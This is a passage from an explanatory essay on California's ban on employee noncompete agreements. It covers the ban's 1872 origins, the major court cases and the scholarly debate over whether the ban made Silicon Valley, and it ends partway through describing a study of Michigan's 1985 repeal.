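# California's noncompete ban and the mobility of AI researchers

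## What a noncompete is, and how California came to void it in 1872

A noncompete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor, or start one, for a set time after leaving a job. Most American states enforce such promises if their terms are reasonable. California does not, under a rule that dates to its 1872 civil code. The rule matters for artificial intelligence because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies that build the most capable models are based in or near San Francisco.

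Suppose a researcher leaves one San Francisco laboratory for another. She can resign on a Friday and start the new job on Monday. Even if her old contract bars her from working for a competitor for a year, no California court should enforce that clause. If both laboratories were in Boston, the same clause, properly drafted, could keep her out of the new job for the whole year, but her old employer would have to give her something in return, such as half her base salary during that time.

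Even in San Francisco, she faces some restrictions and losses when she leaves. A confidentiality agreement, a promise not to disclose or use the employer's private information, still binds her but lets her work where she likes. A nonsolicitation clause is a promise not to approach the former employer's customers or staff. California courts have struck down both the customer and the staff versions when they apply after the job ends, as a 2024 alert from the law firm WSGR explains. Even without a contract, an employer can bring a trade secret claim against someone who wrongfully takes, discloses or uses information that is valuable because it is secret. She also loses her unvested equity, which is stock she has not yet earned by staying long enough, whoever her next employer is. The California Supreme Court accepted such forfeitures in 2009 in a case about a bank's incentive pay (Lipsig and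 Wohl, 2009, *California Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture of Incentive Compensation*).

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson explained why employers who already have confidentiality agreements and trade secret law still want noncompetes. Trade secret law forbids the use of certain knowledge, so the employer has to prove that the knowledge was secret, that it took reasonable care to keep it secret, and that the new employer misused it. Secrets are hard to distinguish from an engineer's general skill, and the lawsuits are slow and expensive. A noncompete avoids most of these problems because it blocks the move itself. It typically lasts one or two years, and by then much of what the employee knew about a fast-moving technology has lost its competitive value.

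### The test that most states apply

The American approach comes from England, where courts were at first hostile to any promise that kept people from their trade. Gilson recounts the usual explanation, the shortage of labour after the Black Death of 1348. In Dyer's Case, in 1414, a judge refused to enforce such a promise and swore that the plaintiff deserved prison until he paid a fine to the king. But after an English court decided a dispute over the lease of a bakehouse in 1711, judges generally upheld promises not to compete made as part of the sale of a business. They examined employees' promises more closely, and struck them down if they lasted too long or covered too large an area.

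This grew into a rule of reason, which most states still use. A court will enforce an employee's noncompete if its duration and territory are no greater than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, and if enforcement would not otherwise harm the public. Massachusetts, a typical example, had adopted the test by 1869. Its courts recognize three main legitimate interests: trade secrets, other confidential information, and goodwill, meaning the loyalty of customers. An employer's wish to avoid competition is not enough. In 1970 the state's highest court refused to enforce a noncompete against an employee who knew no trade secrets and whose competition would have been ordinary. Four years later it upheld a salesman's two-year restriction but reduced the territory to the area he had served.

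Employers who went to court there in the 1990s usually won. Gilson cites a count of ten rulings between February 1994 and July 1996 on preliminary injunctions, orders that stop a person from taking the new job while the lawsuit is running. Courts granted the injunction in eight of the ten cases. That is a small sample, and employers presumably sue when they expect to succeed, but an employee thinking of leaving would have had to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

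The state has since limited noncompetes by statute, in the *Massachusetts Noncompetition Agreement Act*. The restriction may not run for more than twelve months, or two years if the employee took the employer's property or breached a fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that senior staff in particular owe to a company). A new employee must receive the agreement with the formal offer or ten business days before starting, whichever is earlier, and it must mention the right to consult a lawyer. The employer must also provide either an agreed benefit or continued pay of at least half the employee's highest base salary in the previous two years. The act's name for this pay is "garden leave", a term that more often means a paid notice period before the job ends. An employer cannot enforce a noncompete against someone it has laid off or dismissed without cause.

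How much of the year the researcher in Boston loses would depend on the details. The act presumes a restriction to be reasonable if it covers only the kinds of work she did in her last two years, and only the places where she worked or had a "material presence or influence". A ban on training language models for a rival would fit the limit on kinds of work well. The geographic limit might help her very little if the rival is in the same city. She could perhaps take a different kind of job at the new laboratory, but that is unlikely to be the job it wanted her for.

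### A New York draft and a new state

California's rule began as a proposal for New York. David Dudley Field, a lawyer there, campaigned for decades to replace law scattered through judges' opinions with written codes, and in 1865 he produced a draft Civil Code. New York's legislature passed the code twice between 1879 and 1882, but the governor vetoed it both times and it never took effect there.

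The same draft met a practical need in California, which had joined the Union in 1850 with a mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law. The legislature adopted English common law that year, but Mexican land grants and the treaty that ended the Mexican-American War kept parts of the older law in force. Joseph Baldwin, a judge who wrote about the period in 1863, described courts working "almost without a standard". Several governors in the 1860s, including Leland Stanford, asked for a code. A first commission, appointed in 1868, lost its mandate after it announced that it would abolish the grand jury. Its successor adopted Field's Civil Code as a whole in 1871, and the legislature enacted it in 1872.

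One section of the code voided contracts that restrained people from exercising a lawful profession, trade or business. Two other sections made exceptions. Someone who sold the goodwill of a business could promise not to carry on a similar one within a specified county, and partners who were breaking up could make a similar promise for the town where they had worked together. Field made no exception for employees, which is why California's law differs from Massachusetts's.

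It is unclear whether he meant it. Gilson found from the drafts and their notes that the sections on restraint of trade were a late addition, absent from the version that Field's commission had circulated to judges and lawyers in 1862. The accompanying comment complained that recent decisions had allowed such contracts "to a very dangerous extent". Its two examples were a deal over passenger steamboats on the Hudson River and the sale of a law practice whose seller had promised not to practise anywhere in Great Britain for twenty years. The Californian commissioners added some local cases about boats and asphalt paving. None of these examples or cases concerned an employee who changed jobs.

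Gilson concluded that California's rule was a historical accident and that nobody in 1872 intended it as innovation policy. There is good evidence for this. Dakota Territory adopted a similar code in 1877, and Montana did so in 1895. The historian Lawrence Friedman explained that such codes succeeded in the West because thinly settled places needed a legal system quickly. The argument that the rule created Silicon Valley dates only from the 1990s.

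The commissioners may not even have thought they were abolishing the rule of reason. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020), Justice Goodwin Liu pointed out that their note treated the new section as consistent with two earlier California decisions that had applied the rule. One of those decisions had upheld a promise not to compete because its limits were not unreasonable. If the commissioners meant what they wrote, the strict ban on employee noncompetes owes more to the code's wording, and to later judges who took it literally, than to anyone's plan in 1872.

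### The words of section 16600

In 1941 the legislature moved the provision from section 1673 of the Civil Code to section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code without changing its substance. Apart from amendments that took effect in 2024, the text is one sentence: except as the rest of the chapter permits, "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession ...".

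"Void" means that the promise has no legal force, so the employee can ignore it without the employer's permission, and the employer cannot use it to win damages or an injunction. "To that extent" limits the effect to the offending clause, so the rest of the contract stands, including the pay terms and any valid confidentiality agreement. "Restrained" has caused the most argument, because a contract can make competition costly without forbidding it. The word "unreasonable" does not appear, so a Californian employee does not have to show that a one-year ban is too long or a territory too wide.

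The opening words preserve the exceptions for people who give up a business. Under the sale-of-business exception, now in section 16601, someone who sells a company or their shares in it may validly promise not to compete with it. Neighbouring sections have similar rules for people who leave partnerships and limited liability companies. A researcher who sells a start-up to a large laboratory can therefore be bound by a noncompete, while one the laboratory simply hires cannot. The section also does not generally entitle employees to compete with their current employer. According to WSGR, a California appeals court confirmed in 2020 that an employer may forbid its staff to work for a rival on the side.

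### How courts read the rule before 2008

The California Supreme Court read the statute literally in early cases about people who had sold their interest in a business. In 1899 it refused to enforce a promise to stay out of bill posting, made by a man who had sold his shares in an advertising company. In 1916 it threw out a clause requiring a man who had sold his stock in a foundry company to pay $5,000 if he competed. The exception for goodwill did not yet mention sales of shares. The 1941 revision added them and left the rule for employees unchanged.

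The same judges were more lenient about contracts between companies. Liu's survey includes a 1909 decision that let an olive oil producer fix the resale price of its product, and a 1937 decision that upheld an exclusive deal between a distillery and a whiskey merchant. In such cases the court looked for an unreasonable effect on trade, such as a monopoly. Courts thus came to read the same sentence of law strictly for workers and sellers of businesses but flexibly for commercial dealings. Liu relied on that history when he confirmed the flexible reading for companies in 2020.

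The leading employment case of the period, *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), concerned a pension. Michael Muggill left Donnelley on 1 July 1960, having met all the conditions of its retirement plan. He joined a competitor in October, and in December the plan's committee told him that his payments had ended, because the plan allowed it to stop the annuity of anyone who competed with the company. The plan did not forbid him to take the new job, but Chief Justice Roger Traynor still held the clause void. Drawing on the 1916 foundry case, he reasoned that having to give up money in order to compete makes a person less free to do so.

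The decision draws a distinction that matters to anyone paid largely in stock. Muggill had already earned his pension and lost it because he joined a competitor. The bank's employees in the 2009 case lost pay that had not yet vested, and would have lost it even if they had left to retire. A California employer may therefore reward people for staying, but under *Muggill* it may not take back pay they have already earned because they join a rival.

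Employers with offices in several states instead wrote another state's law into their contracts. Merrill Lynch, the New York stockbroker, had a profit-sharing plan under which an employee who resigned and joined a competitor forfeited benefits. The plan specified New York law, and both sides agreed that the forfeiture was valid under that law. Ronald Frame, a former employee, challenged it in California. California courts normally respect a choice-of-law clause, the contract term that names the state whose law governs, when that state has a real connection with the deal. But in *Frame v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith, Inc.* (1971), Justice Christian held that they will not do so if the result would violate a strong public policy of California, and that section 16600 expresses such a policy.

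Frame won only in part, because he had signed a stock exchange form that contained an agreement to arbitrate. The court sent the whole dispute to an arbitrator but said Frame could challenge the award afterwards if it enforced an unlawful term. His colleague David Ware had worked in Merrill Lynch's San Francisco office from 1958 until 1969, when he resigned and took a similar job with a competitor in the same city. A California appeals court voided the forfeiture in Ware's case in 1972, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed its judgment the following year in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith, Inc. v. Ware*.

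*Frame* did not bind courts outside California. Gilson describes a manager named Sickles, who left Ferrofluidics, a New England maker of seals for semiconductor equipment, in 1990 and moved to California to start a competing business. His lawyers had told him that California generally did not recognise noncompetes. Each side rushed to a court of its own choosing. Ferrofluidics got its ruling first, from a federal court in New Hampshire, which enforced the noncompete for three years, and the appeals court upheld the order.

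Federal judges in the West were not always stricter with employers. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered an IBM stock option plan that required an employee to repay his gains if he joined a competitor within six months of exercising the options. The court applied New York law, as the plan specified, and found no conflict with any fundamental policy of California, according to the law firm Cooley's *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures*. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Muggill* and *Frame*. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), some courts also upheld clauses that barred a person from only a small part of their field, such as work for particular customers. This "narrow restraint" reading lasted until the California Supreme Court rejected it in 2008.

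*Muggill* itself added to the uncertainty. Traynor wrote that section 16600 invalidates noncompetes in employment contracts "unless they are necessary to protect the employer's trade secrets". The remark was dictum, a comment not needed to decide the case, because nobody had accused Muggill of taking secrets. Later judges repeated it. *Frame* left open whether a broad clause might survive if a court read it as covering only breaches of confidence and misuse of trade secrets.

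Taken literally, the remark could undo most of the ban in a research industry, where nearly every senior employee knows something secret. It seems to have had little effect. Gilson looked for a case where a California court had enforced a noncompete on this ground and found none. In one of the decisions that employers cited, the judge had found no secrets to protect. Another applied Colorado law, and a third only upheld the dismissal of an employee who had been helping competitors. Gilson's search is good evidence that the exception was weak, though it can't prove that no court would ever apply it.

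Employers had similar hopes for the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets a court block an employee from taking a new job that they could not do without using the old employer's secrets. In the 1990s, a federal court applying Illinois law used it to make a PepsiCo manager who had signed no noncompete wait six months before starting at Quaker Oats. Gilson warned that the doctrine would let employers evade section 16600 if California judges accepted it. A California appeals court rejected it in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*.

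These disputes are all between private employers, but the same freedom to leave would affect a state-run project. This is a hypothetical national programme in which the US government directs the development of the most capable AI, as owner, employer or sole customer. Such a project would depend on a small number of researchers, many of them in California. If it could not stop them from resigning and joining a rival, it would have to keep them by other means.

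## The 1990s argument that the law made Silicon Valley

The claim that California's rule created Silicon Valley grew out of *Regional Advantage* (1994), by the Berkeley political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian, although the book credited something else. It compared the Valley with Route 128, the highway around Boston where many leading computer companies had their offices. Both regions had grown up around universities after the Second World War, with heavy military funding. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley, but by 1975 the two were about level. By 1990 the Valley had 265,000 high-technology jobs and Route 128 had 150,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*.

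Saxenian (1996), in *Inside-Out*, a shorter version of the argument, attributed the difference to how companies in each place dealt with one another. Valley firms specialised, bought parts from other specialists, talked to competitors and hired one another's engineers, so a good idea in one company soon reached the rest. Boston's Route 128 firms made most of what they needed themselves, kept their methods secret and expected loyalty from their staff. That worked while technology changed slowly, but when change sped up in the 1980s, they were tied to products that customers no longer wanted.

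One of her examples was Apollo Computer, a Massachusetts start-up that pioneered the engineering workstation, a powerful desktop machine for technical work, in 1980. By most accounts Apollo had a better product than its Californian rival, Sun Microsystems, which started in 1982. But Apollo's managers had all come from the same local minicomputer company, and they followed its habits by designing their own processor and an operating system that was incompatible with other machines. Sun's founders, all in their twenties, adopted the existing UNIX system and published their specifications. Apollo fell behind in 1987, and Hewlett-Packard bought it in 1989.

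Saxenian also rejected costs and military spending as explanations. Land, office space and labor cost more in the Valley than along Route 128, and taxes were about the same. Route 128 depended more on military contracts, but its electronics industry began to shrink in 1984, when the value of those contracts was still rising.

The evidence that Silicon Valley engineers changed jobs unusually often is decent but thin. Staff turnover at the region's electronics firms averaged more than 35 percent a year in the 1970s. Gilson also cites a study of semiconductor engineers who held patents, which found that those in Silicon Valley moved between local employers eight times as often as those around Route 128. One engineer told Saxenian that changing jobs hardly disturbed family life: "You just drove off in another direction on Monday morning." Rob Valletta, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank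 of San Francisco, noted that Saxenian relied largely on such interviews. He found some firmer support in a late-1980s survey of 275 semiconductor engineers, which showed higher turnover in the Valley than in the rest of the country.

### Gilson's reply

Gilson accepted nearly all of this description but thought culture was an incomplete explanation. Local customs and successful industries usually suit each other, so a match between them does not show which came first. He wanted to know why the Valley had developed a culture of job-hopping when Boston, with equally good universities, had not.

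His answer starts with the question of why high-technology companies crowd into one expensive valley when information can be sent anywhere at almost no cost. He argued that they do so because much of what they need is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. This includes knowledge of what fails, so an engineer who has seen a manufacturing technique fail will not waste a new employer's time on it.

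Engineers who change jobs take this know-how to other firms, a form of what economists call knowledge spillover. The old employer loses, but Gilson thought a region could gain more than its firms lost, because of the way products age. Firms making a new product cluster together because they depend on know-how. Once the product becomes standard, companies can make it wherever labour is cheap, as happened when Valley firms moved chip assembly to Asia. The region then declines unless it invents something else. In Gilson's account, spillovers let the Valley do that repeatedly, while Route 128 declined with the minicomputer, the mid-sized machine that had made it rich.

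A noncompete stops the spillover because the engineer's inside knowledge is out of date by the time the clause expires, so the new employer gets little beyond general skills. If most firms in a region use and enforce noncompetes, too little know-how circulates to sustain innovation across the region.

Gilson argues that employers in each region learned what the courts would let them do, and that the local culture followed. The two states' laws had diverged by 1872, long before either region had an electronics industry. Silicon Valley employers did sue former staff early on. Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes Saxenian's own finding that these lawsuits "proved inconclusive or protracted", after which most firms accepted high turnover as part of doing business. On Route 128, by contrast, the minicomputer maker Data General repeatedly sued competitors and former employees.

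The ban came about eighty years before Silicon Valley's electronics boom, but this is weak evidence that it caused the boom, since nothing similar happened for most of that time. Gilson credited the start of the boom to Stanford, and especially to Frederick Terman, the engineering dean who built up the university's links with local companies, rather than to the ban. In his theory, the law kept the region going after its first products had aged.

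This division also helps Gilson explain why Route 128 did so well at first. Many of its early companies came out of university laboratories, which were non-profit and, he thought, very unlikely to have asked for noncompetes. Scientists from a single MIT laboratory founded more than fifty companies, including Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which became Boston's largest computer maker. Noncompetes would have started to matter only when the next generation of engineers wanted to leave companies like DEC. However, Gilson inferred that the laboratories didn't use noncompetes from their non-profit status and did not check their contracts.

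### Why firms would not free their staff voluntarily

Gilson argued that companies may not allow mobility without a law, even if it is good for the whole region, because they face a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. The following example is not Gilson's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a region has two firms, A and B, and each decides whether to let its engineers leave for the other or to restrain them with noncompetes. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

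| | B lets staff go | B restrains staff |
|---|---|---|
| **A lets staff go** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A restrains staff** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B lets its staff leave, A earns 2 by doing the same but 5 by restraining its own staff, because it then gains B's know-how and gives up none. If B restrains its staff, A loses 3 by letting its own leave and breaks even by restraining them. A therefore does better to restrain its staff whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with nothing, although each would have earned 2 if both had let their staff leave. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

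A promise between the firms would not solve the problem, because each would still gain by breaking its promise. A law that voids noncompetes removes the bottom row and the right-hand column, leaving only the cell where both firms earn 2. The firms do not have to trust each other or even know that mobility is good for them. In Gilson's account, Silicon Valley's employers only had to learn, from their own failed lawsuits or someone else's, that trying to restrain employees did not work.

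The example depends heavily on the 2 in the top left corner. Firms that cannot keep their know-how may spend less on research or training, which leaves less know-how to share. If that loss were large enough, the 2 would become, say, −1, and the ban would force both firms into an outcome worse than mutual restraint. Gilson said this was an empirical question. As a rough test, he pointed out that a company that objected to the ban could move its research to another state. He saw Valley firms moving factories away, but not laboratories. In 1998 the Swiss drug company Novartis chose La Jolla, in southern California, for a $250 million genetics institute created solely to produce intellectual property. Gilson rightly called this example casual empiricism, since the site was next to a research institute with which Novartis already had a $200 million agreement.

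Employers could also have responded by paying less. Training is worth more to engineers if they may take valuable know-how to their next job, so in standard economic theory they should accept lower wages in return. Gilson found no evidence that Valley salaries were systematically lower than those on Route 128, and Saxenian reported that they were higher. Gilson also saw no sign that firms were dividing up the work so that no engineer learned enough to harm them by leaving, which would have been inefficient in any case. His explanation was that employers had learned from experience that they gained more from mobility than they lost. By then, a firm that cut wages on its own would have lost its engineers.

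That explanation is plausible but hard to test. A booming industry or expensive housing could have kept wages in the Valley high and hidden a discount for mobility. Later events also make it doubtful that employers were so content. From 2005, Apple, Google and several other Valley companies made secret no-poach agreements, promising not to recruit each other's staff, until the US Department of Justice stopped them. Firms that believed mobility was good for them would have had no reason to do this. The agreements fit the table better than Gilson's account of what employers had learned, because employers still wanted to restrain their staff and looked for another way when they could not enforce noncompetes.

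### Hyde's rival account and the Informix lawsuit

The law professor Alan Hyde agreed that the law mattered but disagreed about which law. Hyde (1998), in *Silicon Valley's High-Velocity Labor Market*, described a region where firms hired people for short periods and often lost them to competitors or start-ups. He argued that this worked more like a market for information than an ordinary labour market. Firms wasted less effort solving the same problem separately, and the industry settled on good solutions sooner. Hyde thought these gains probably outweighed the risk that companies would do too little research because they could not protect their secrets.

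In a longer manuscript that Gilson discusses, Hyde traced all this to weak protection of trade secrets. Some California judges had remarked that a noncompete was valid when it protected a trade secret. Hyde reasoned that, if so, a noncompete gave an employer nothing that trade secret law did not already provide, so the regions had to differ in how strictly people enforced that law. As evidence, he noted that when investors funded a start-up, its lawyers had to give an opinion that it had the right to use its technology. Valley lawyers did so using a narrower definition of a trade secret than the one in the statute. He suggested that they could do this because they knew the founders' old employers would not sue. A company that sued its former engineers would find it harder to hire new ones.

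Gilson replied that California's statute suggested broader protection for trade secrets, because when the state adopted a model trade secrets act in the 1980s, it left out a phrase that would have denied protection to information others could easily find out for themselves. He added that Hyde had cited no cases showing that California judges were more lenient than those in Massachusetts, and that proving misuse of tacit knowledge was about as difficult in either state. On reputation, he argued that engineers will punish an employer for suing only if they already think people should be free to leave, which left the origin of that attitude unexplained.

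Gilson's account of the written law is stronger, but Hyde's observation about practice still holds, and the two accounts are fairly compatible. The ban took away employers' easiest legal means of keeping workers from joining competitors. Trade secret suits were harder to use, and their cost and embarrassment discouraged employers from filing them. Hyde seems to have moved closer to Gilson. In the Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced*, he described noncompetes as completely unenforceable in California and argued that most other places would benefit from the same rule.

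Gilson illustrated the stigma of suing with a dispute between two Silicon Valley database companies. In January 1997 eleven programmers left Informix for Oracle, its larger rival. Oracle publicized the dispute in newspaper advertisements and on billboards along the highway past its headquarters. By Oracle's account, Informix's chief executive went to the home of Oracle's chief executive the day the programmers left to demand the "runaway" employees back, and Informix sued all eleven the next day. Oracle advised Informix to "Hire programmers not lawyers" and told Informix's customers to call Oracle.

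Informix dropped the lawsuit, said that its former employees had not disclosed confidential information, and expressed regret for having suggested otherwise, Tech Monitor reported. This supports the view that it was embarrassing for a company to sue its engineers. But the billboards were the work of a competitor that wanted Informix's customers, so they are weak evidence of what other engineers thought.

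The case also has little to do with section 16600. The eleven worked in Portland, Oregon, and Informix filed its trade secret suit there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Informix Sues Over Trade Secrets* (1997). Informix said the court had temporarily ordered them not to reveal its secrets or recruit their old colleagues. Oracle planned to put the team in charge of a new development centre, also in Portland. Both companies were Californian, but the dispute was over staff in Oregon and was fought under trade secret law, which both states had.

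### Other states with the same rule

North Dakota's experience suggests that the ban alone was not enough to create a technology industry. The state inherited the same code as California's from Dakota Territory, and its courts also refuse to enforce employees' noncompetes. But when the San Francisco Fed compared the fifteen states where technology workers made up the largest share of employment in 2000, North Dakota was not among them. Montana's statute has the same origin, but the state is not a fair test of the ban because its courts later upheld employees' noncompetes that they thought reasonable.

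North Dakota also bans noncompetes, which shows that a ban alone is not sufficient to create a Silicon Valley. A ban could still matter elsewhere, because North Dakota has no Stanford or cluster of rival electronics firms and so has few knowledge spillovers to protect. Gilson's theory requires both a ban and a cluster, and for a long time California was the only large example of the two together.

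Valletta asked whether software and internet companies, where new ideas mattered most, grew unusually fast between 1995 and 2000 compared with each state's technology sector as a whole. They did in California and Colorado, both of which he counted as banning noncompetes. They also did in Arizona and New Hampshire, where employers could enforce noncompetes, although pay rose more slowly in those two states. Washington did very well because Microsoft had settled near Seattle, which was unrelated to noncompete law. Colorado's classification is doubtful, since other legal scholars do not list it among the states that banned most noncompetes. With only one or two states in the comparison that banned noncompetes, a single company's choice of city could change the result.

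### The case against the legal explanation

In 2020 two law professors, Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, published the most thorough critique of Gilson's account. They argued that California and Massachusetts differed less in practice than he had supposed. In the 1980s and 1990s, a California employer had some hope of enforcing a narrowly drafted restriction in federal court, or of winning in another state first. It could tie a noncompete to certain deferred pay plans, because federal employee benefits law overrode California law. It could also use patents and unvested stock to discourage people from leaving. In 1996 the chipmaker AMD persuaded a California court to keep a group of its former employees out of particular jobs at Hyundai, under the "inevitable disclosure" theory that an appeals court rejected in 2002.

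Massachusetts engineers changed employers more than Saxenian's description of lifelong loyalty suggested. Engineers from DEC founded Data General in 1968. A study of 22 Massachusetts computer firms between 1965 and 1975 found that half of their products came directly from technology the founders or staff had worked on for previous employers. Observers in the early 1980s described Boston companies that tried to keep good engineers by offering better pay and more interesting work. Barnett and Sichelman inferred that noncompetes cannot have had much force there, since employers who could hold engineers by contract would not have needed to make such offers.

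Critics of this argument attributed the Valley's success more to its products and its money. Intel's microprocessor could be used in almost anything, while the Boston firms had built specialised machines for technical and industrial customers. The personal computer then destroyed the minicomputer market. In 1979 the federal government let pension funds invest in venture capital, and California's very large public funds tended to invest close to home. Boston also recovered while Massachusetts still enforced noncompetes. In 2015 New England's biotechnology companies raised about $10.6 billion from outside investors, compared with $6.5 billion in the San Francisco Bay Area.

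The point about products is the strongest of these objections, because a region that makes the wrong kind of computer will suffer under any employment law. Gilson could reply that mobility lets a region change products in time. Saxenian's story of Apollo and Sun illustrates how that might happen, but it covers only two companies. Boston's recovery also shows that a region can renew itself without banning noncompetes, though more slowly.

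The claim that the two states' laws barely differed is less convincing. Barnett and Sichelman relied partly on a much later survey, in which about 19 percent of Californian employees had signed a noncompete, roughly the same share as elsewhere. But employees can sign noncompetes that courts won't enforce. Barnett and Sichelman also conceded that Massachusetts employers could be more confident of winning in court, which will matter to an engineer who takes legal advice before resigning. Their inference from the bidding for engineers is also incomplete. Even if a noncompete stops engineers from joining a rival, employers in a tight market still have to persuade them to sign it and to work hard afterwards.

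Comparing two regions that differed in so many ways can't settle how much the ban contributed, so researchers have also run statistical tests across many states. The history supports a modest version of Gilson's thesis, in which the law helped spread engineers' knowledge within an existing cluster. The popular version, that the law made Silicon Valley, overstates the effect of a one-sentence provision.

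Gilson never recommended that other states copy California's ban. He thought the right rule might depend on the industry. In computing, each advance builds on earlier ones, so letting know-how spread brings large gains. A self-contained invention such as the ballpoint pen gives others less to build on, so protecting the inventor does little harm. A state with a different mix of industries might do better under the rule of reason, which lets a judge weigh the public interest case by case. California's companies had already developed under the ban, so he advised that state to keep it. Valletta agreed that the ban had shaped the Valley over a long period and that another region could not simply impose it and expect the same result.

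## What studies of job changes have shown since 2006

Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban let engineers take know-how from one firm to the next, but he had few figures on how often they moved. Most economists who have since measured job changes have found that people move less often where employers can enforce noncompetes, and that they tend to earn less. The evidence that enforcement also reduces innovation is newer and easier to dispute. The main studies cover engineers, inventors and software staff, and none specifically covers frontier AI researchers.

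### Monthly moves in the computer industry

The first good figures on job-to-job mobility, the rate at which employed people move directly from one employer to another, came from a change to a government questionnaire. In January 1994, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, began reading out the employer's name a person had given the month before and asking whether they still worked there. The change was meant to avoid repeating questions, but the answers also recorded job changes without relying on people's memories of moves made years earlier.

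In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) pooled these answers for 1994 to 2001. They kept only men with at least four years of college who lived in one of twenty metropolitan areas with large information technology clusters. Of these men, 2,972 worked in the computer industry, defined broadly to include electronics and industrial machinery, and they supplied data for 8,966 pairs of consecutive months.

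Fallick and colleagues found that 1.95 percent of computer workers changed employer in an average month. Living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by 0.8 percentage points. But when they added a separate variable for California as a whole, the Silicon Valley effect disappeared and the California effect was 1.1 points, more than half the average rate. Computer workers in Los Angeles and San Diego changed employer about as often as those in Silicon Valley. This fits Gilson's hypothesis, because a culture peculiar to Silicon Valley would not explain high mobility 350 miles to the south.

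Californians supplied about 30 percent of the observations, so an average monthly job-change rate of 1.95 percent and a gap of 1.1 points imply rates of roughly 2.7 percent in California and 1.6 percent in the other states. If everyone had the same chance of leaving each month, a laboratory with 1,000 staff would lose about 280 of them to other employers in a year in California, compared with about 180 in the other states. After two years, it would have kept about 52 percent of its original staff in California and 68 percent in the other states. These figures are rough, since the chance of leaving usually falls the longer someone has been in a job.

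The sample of 8,966 pairs of months contains only about 175 job changes, a rate of 1.95 percent, so the evidence for the California effect is thinner than the sample size suggests. Fewer than half of these changes were moves to another employer in the same industry. When the economists counted only those, they found high mobility in Silicon Valley but no separate effect for the rest of California. This is a serious weakness, because noncompetes forbid moves to competitors. The economists replied that official industry codes fit southern California badly. Saxenian had told them that computer clusters there spread into neighbouring industries, especially instrument making, so a move between two related firms could look like a change of industry. That may be right, but the broader count also includes moves that no noncompete would have prevented.

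Fallick and colleagues' comparison of California with Massachusetts was inconclusive. Monthly mobility was 1.2 percentage points higher in California than in the remaining states, and 0.8 points higher in Massachusetts, where employers could enforce noncompetes. The Massachusetts estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could have been zero or as large as California's. The researchers did not see workers' employment contracts, and they acknowledged that local culture might explain the difference.

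Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so it is unlikely that they were simply more restless. The finding also slightly weakens the legal explanation, because section 16600 covers every lawful profession. The economists argued that frequent moves are especially valuable in computing, and they built a model to show why.

### When job-hopping pays

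In the model, a cluster of *g* firms design rival versions of the same computer component. Each firm has one worker and decides how much to spend on training before anyone knows whose design is best. The quality of each design is a random number between zero and some maximum. The expected quality of the best design is g/(g+1) of the maximum, so it rises from two thirds with two firms to ten elevenths with ten.

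The winner then supplies the whole market and hires all the other firms' workers. Each worker therefore has a 1/g chance of staying and a (g−1)/g chance of moving. Training makes workers more productive wherever they end up, but a worker who moves keeps only a share, β, of the value they create in the new job. The rest goes to an employer that paid nothing for the training. The more likely a move is, the less the original firm and its worker invest in training.

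Adding firms to the cluster thus improves the technology but reduces training. In the model, output from training is proportional to g(1 + β(g−1))/(g+1)². It grows with the number of firms only if β is greater than (g−1)/(3g−1). The table shows this output for three cluster sizes, with the output of a two-firm cluster set at 100.

| Firms in the cluster | Chance that a worker moves | Share β needed for growth to pay | Output if workers keep half | Output if workers keep a tenth |
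|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.29 | 125 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.31 | 136 | 64 |

The required share never rises above one third, however many firms there are. Job-hopping is therefore worthwhile for the cluster as a whole when workers have reasonable bargaining power. The gains are largest when innovation has big and unpredictable payoffs. In a summary of the 2005 version, Fallick and colleagues judged that the necessary conditions probably held for computers but not for most other industries. An individual firm might still want noncompetes where they hurt the cluster, which is the collective action problem that Gilson described.

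The model helps show what the argument depends on, but the economists did not measure β. The model also leaves out the possibility that a firm will do less research because its secrets may leak, which is the main worry of people who defend noncompetes.

### Michigan's accidental reversal

Comparing states at one point in time can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of everything else that makes California different. A change in one state's law is more informative, particularly if it was unintended. Michigan made such a change on 27 March 1985, when its legislature repealed a 1905 statute as part of a general reform of antitrust law. The statute, worded much like California's, had made employees' noncompetes void.

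Michigan seems to have repealed its noncompete ban by mistake. For *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) read more than twenty pages of legislative analysis and found no mention of noncompetes as a reason for the bill. They also interviewed two Michigan employment lawyers who had written about the change at the time. One called it "really out of the blue", and the other said lawyers had "backed our way into it". Less than two years after the repeal, the legislature filled the gap with a retroactive test of reasonableness.

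Marx and colleagues followed inventors through patent records and assumed that someone had changed jobs if their successive patents belonged to different companies. Their data covered 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform, in Michigan or in one of ten states, including California, that they classed as not enforcing noncompetes. They then compared the change in Michigan after 1985 with the change in the other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that all the states shared.

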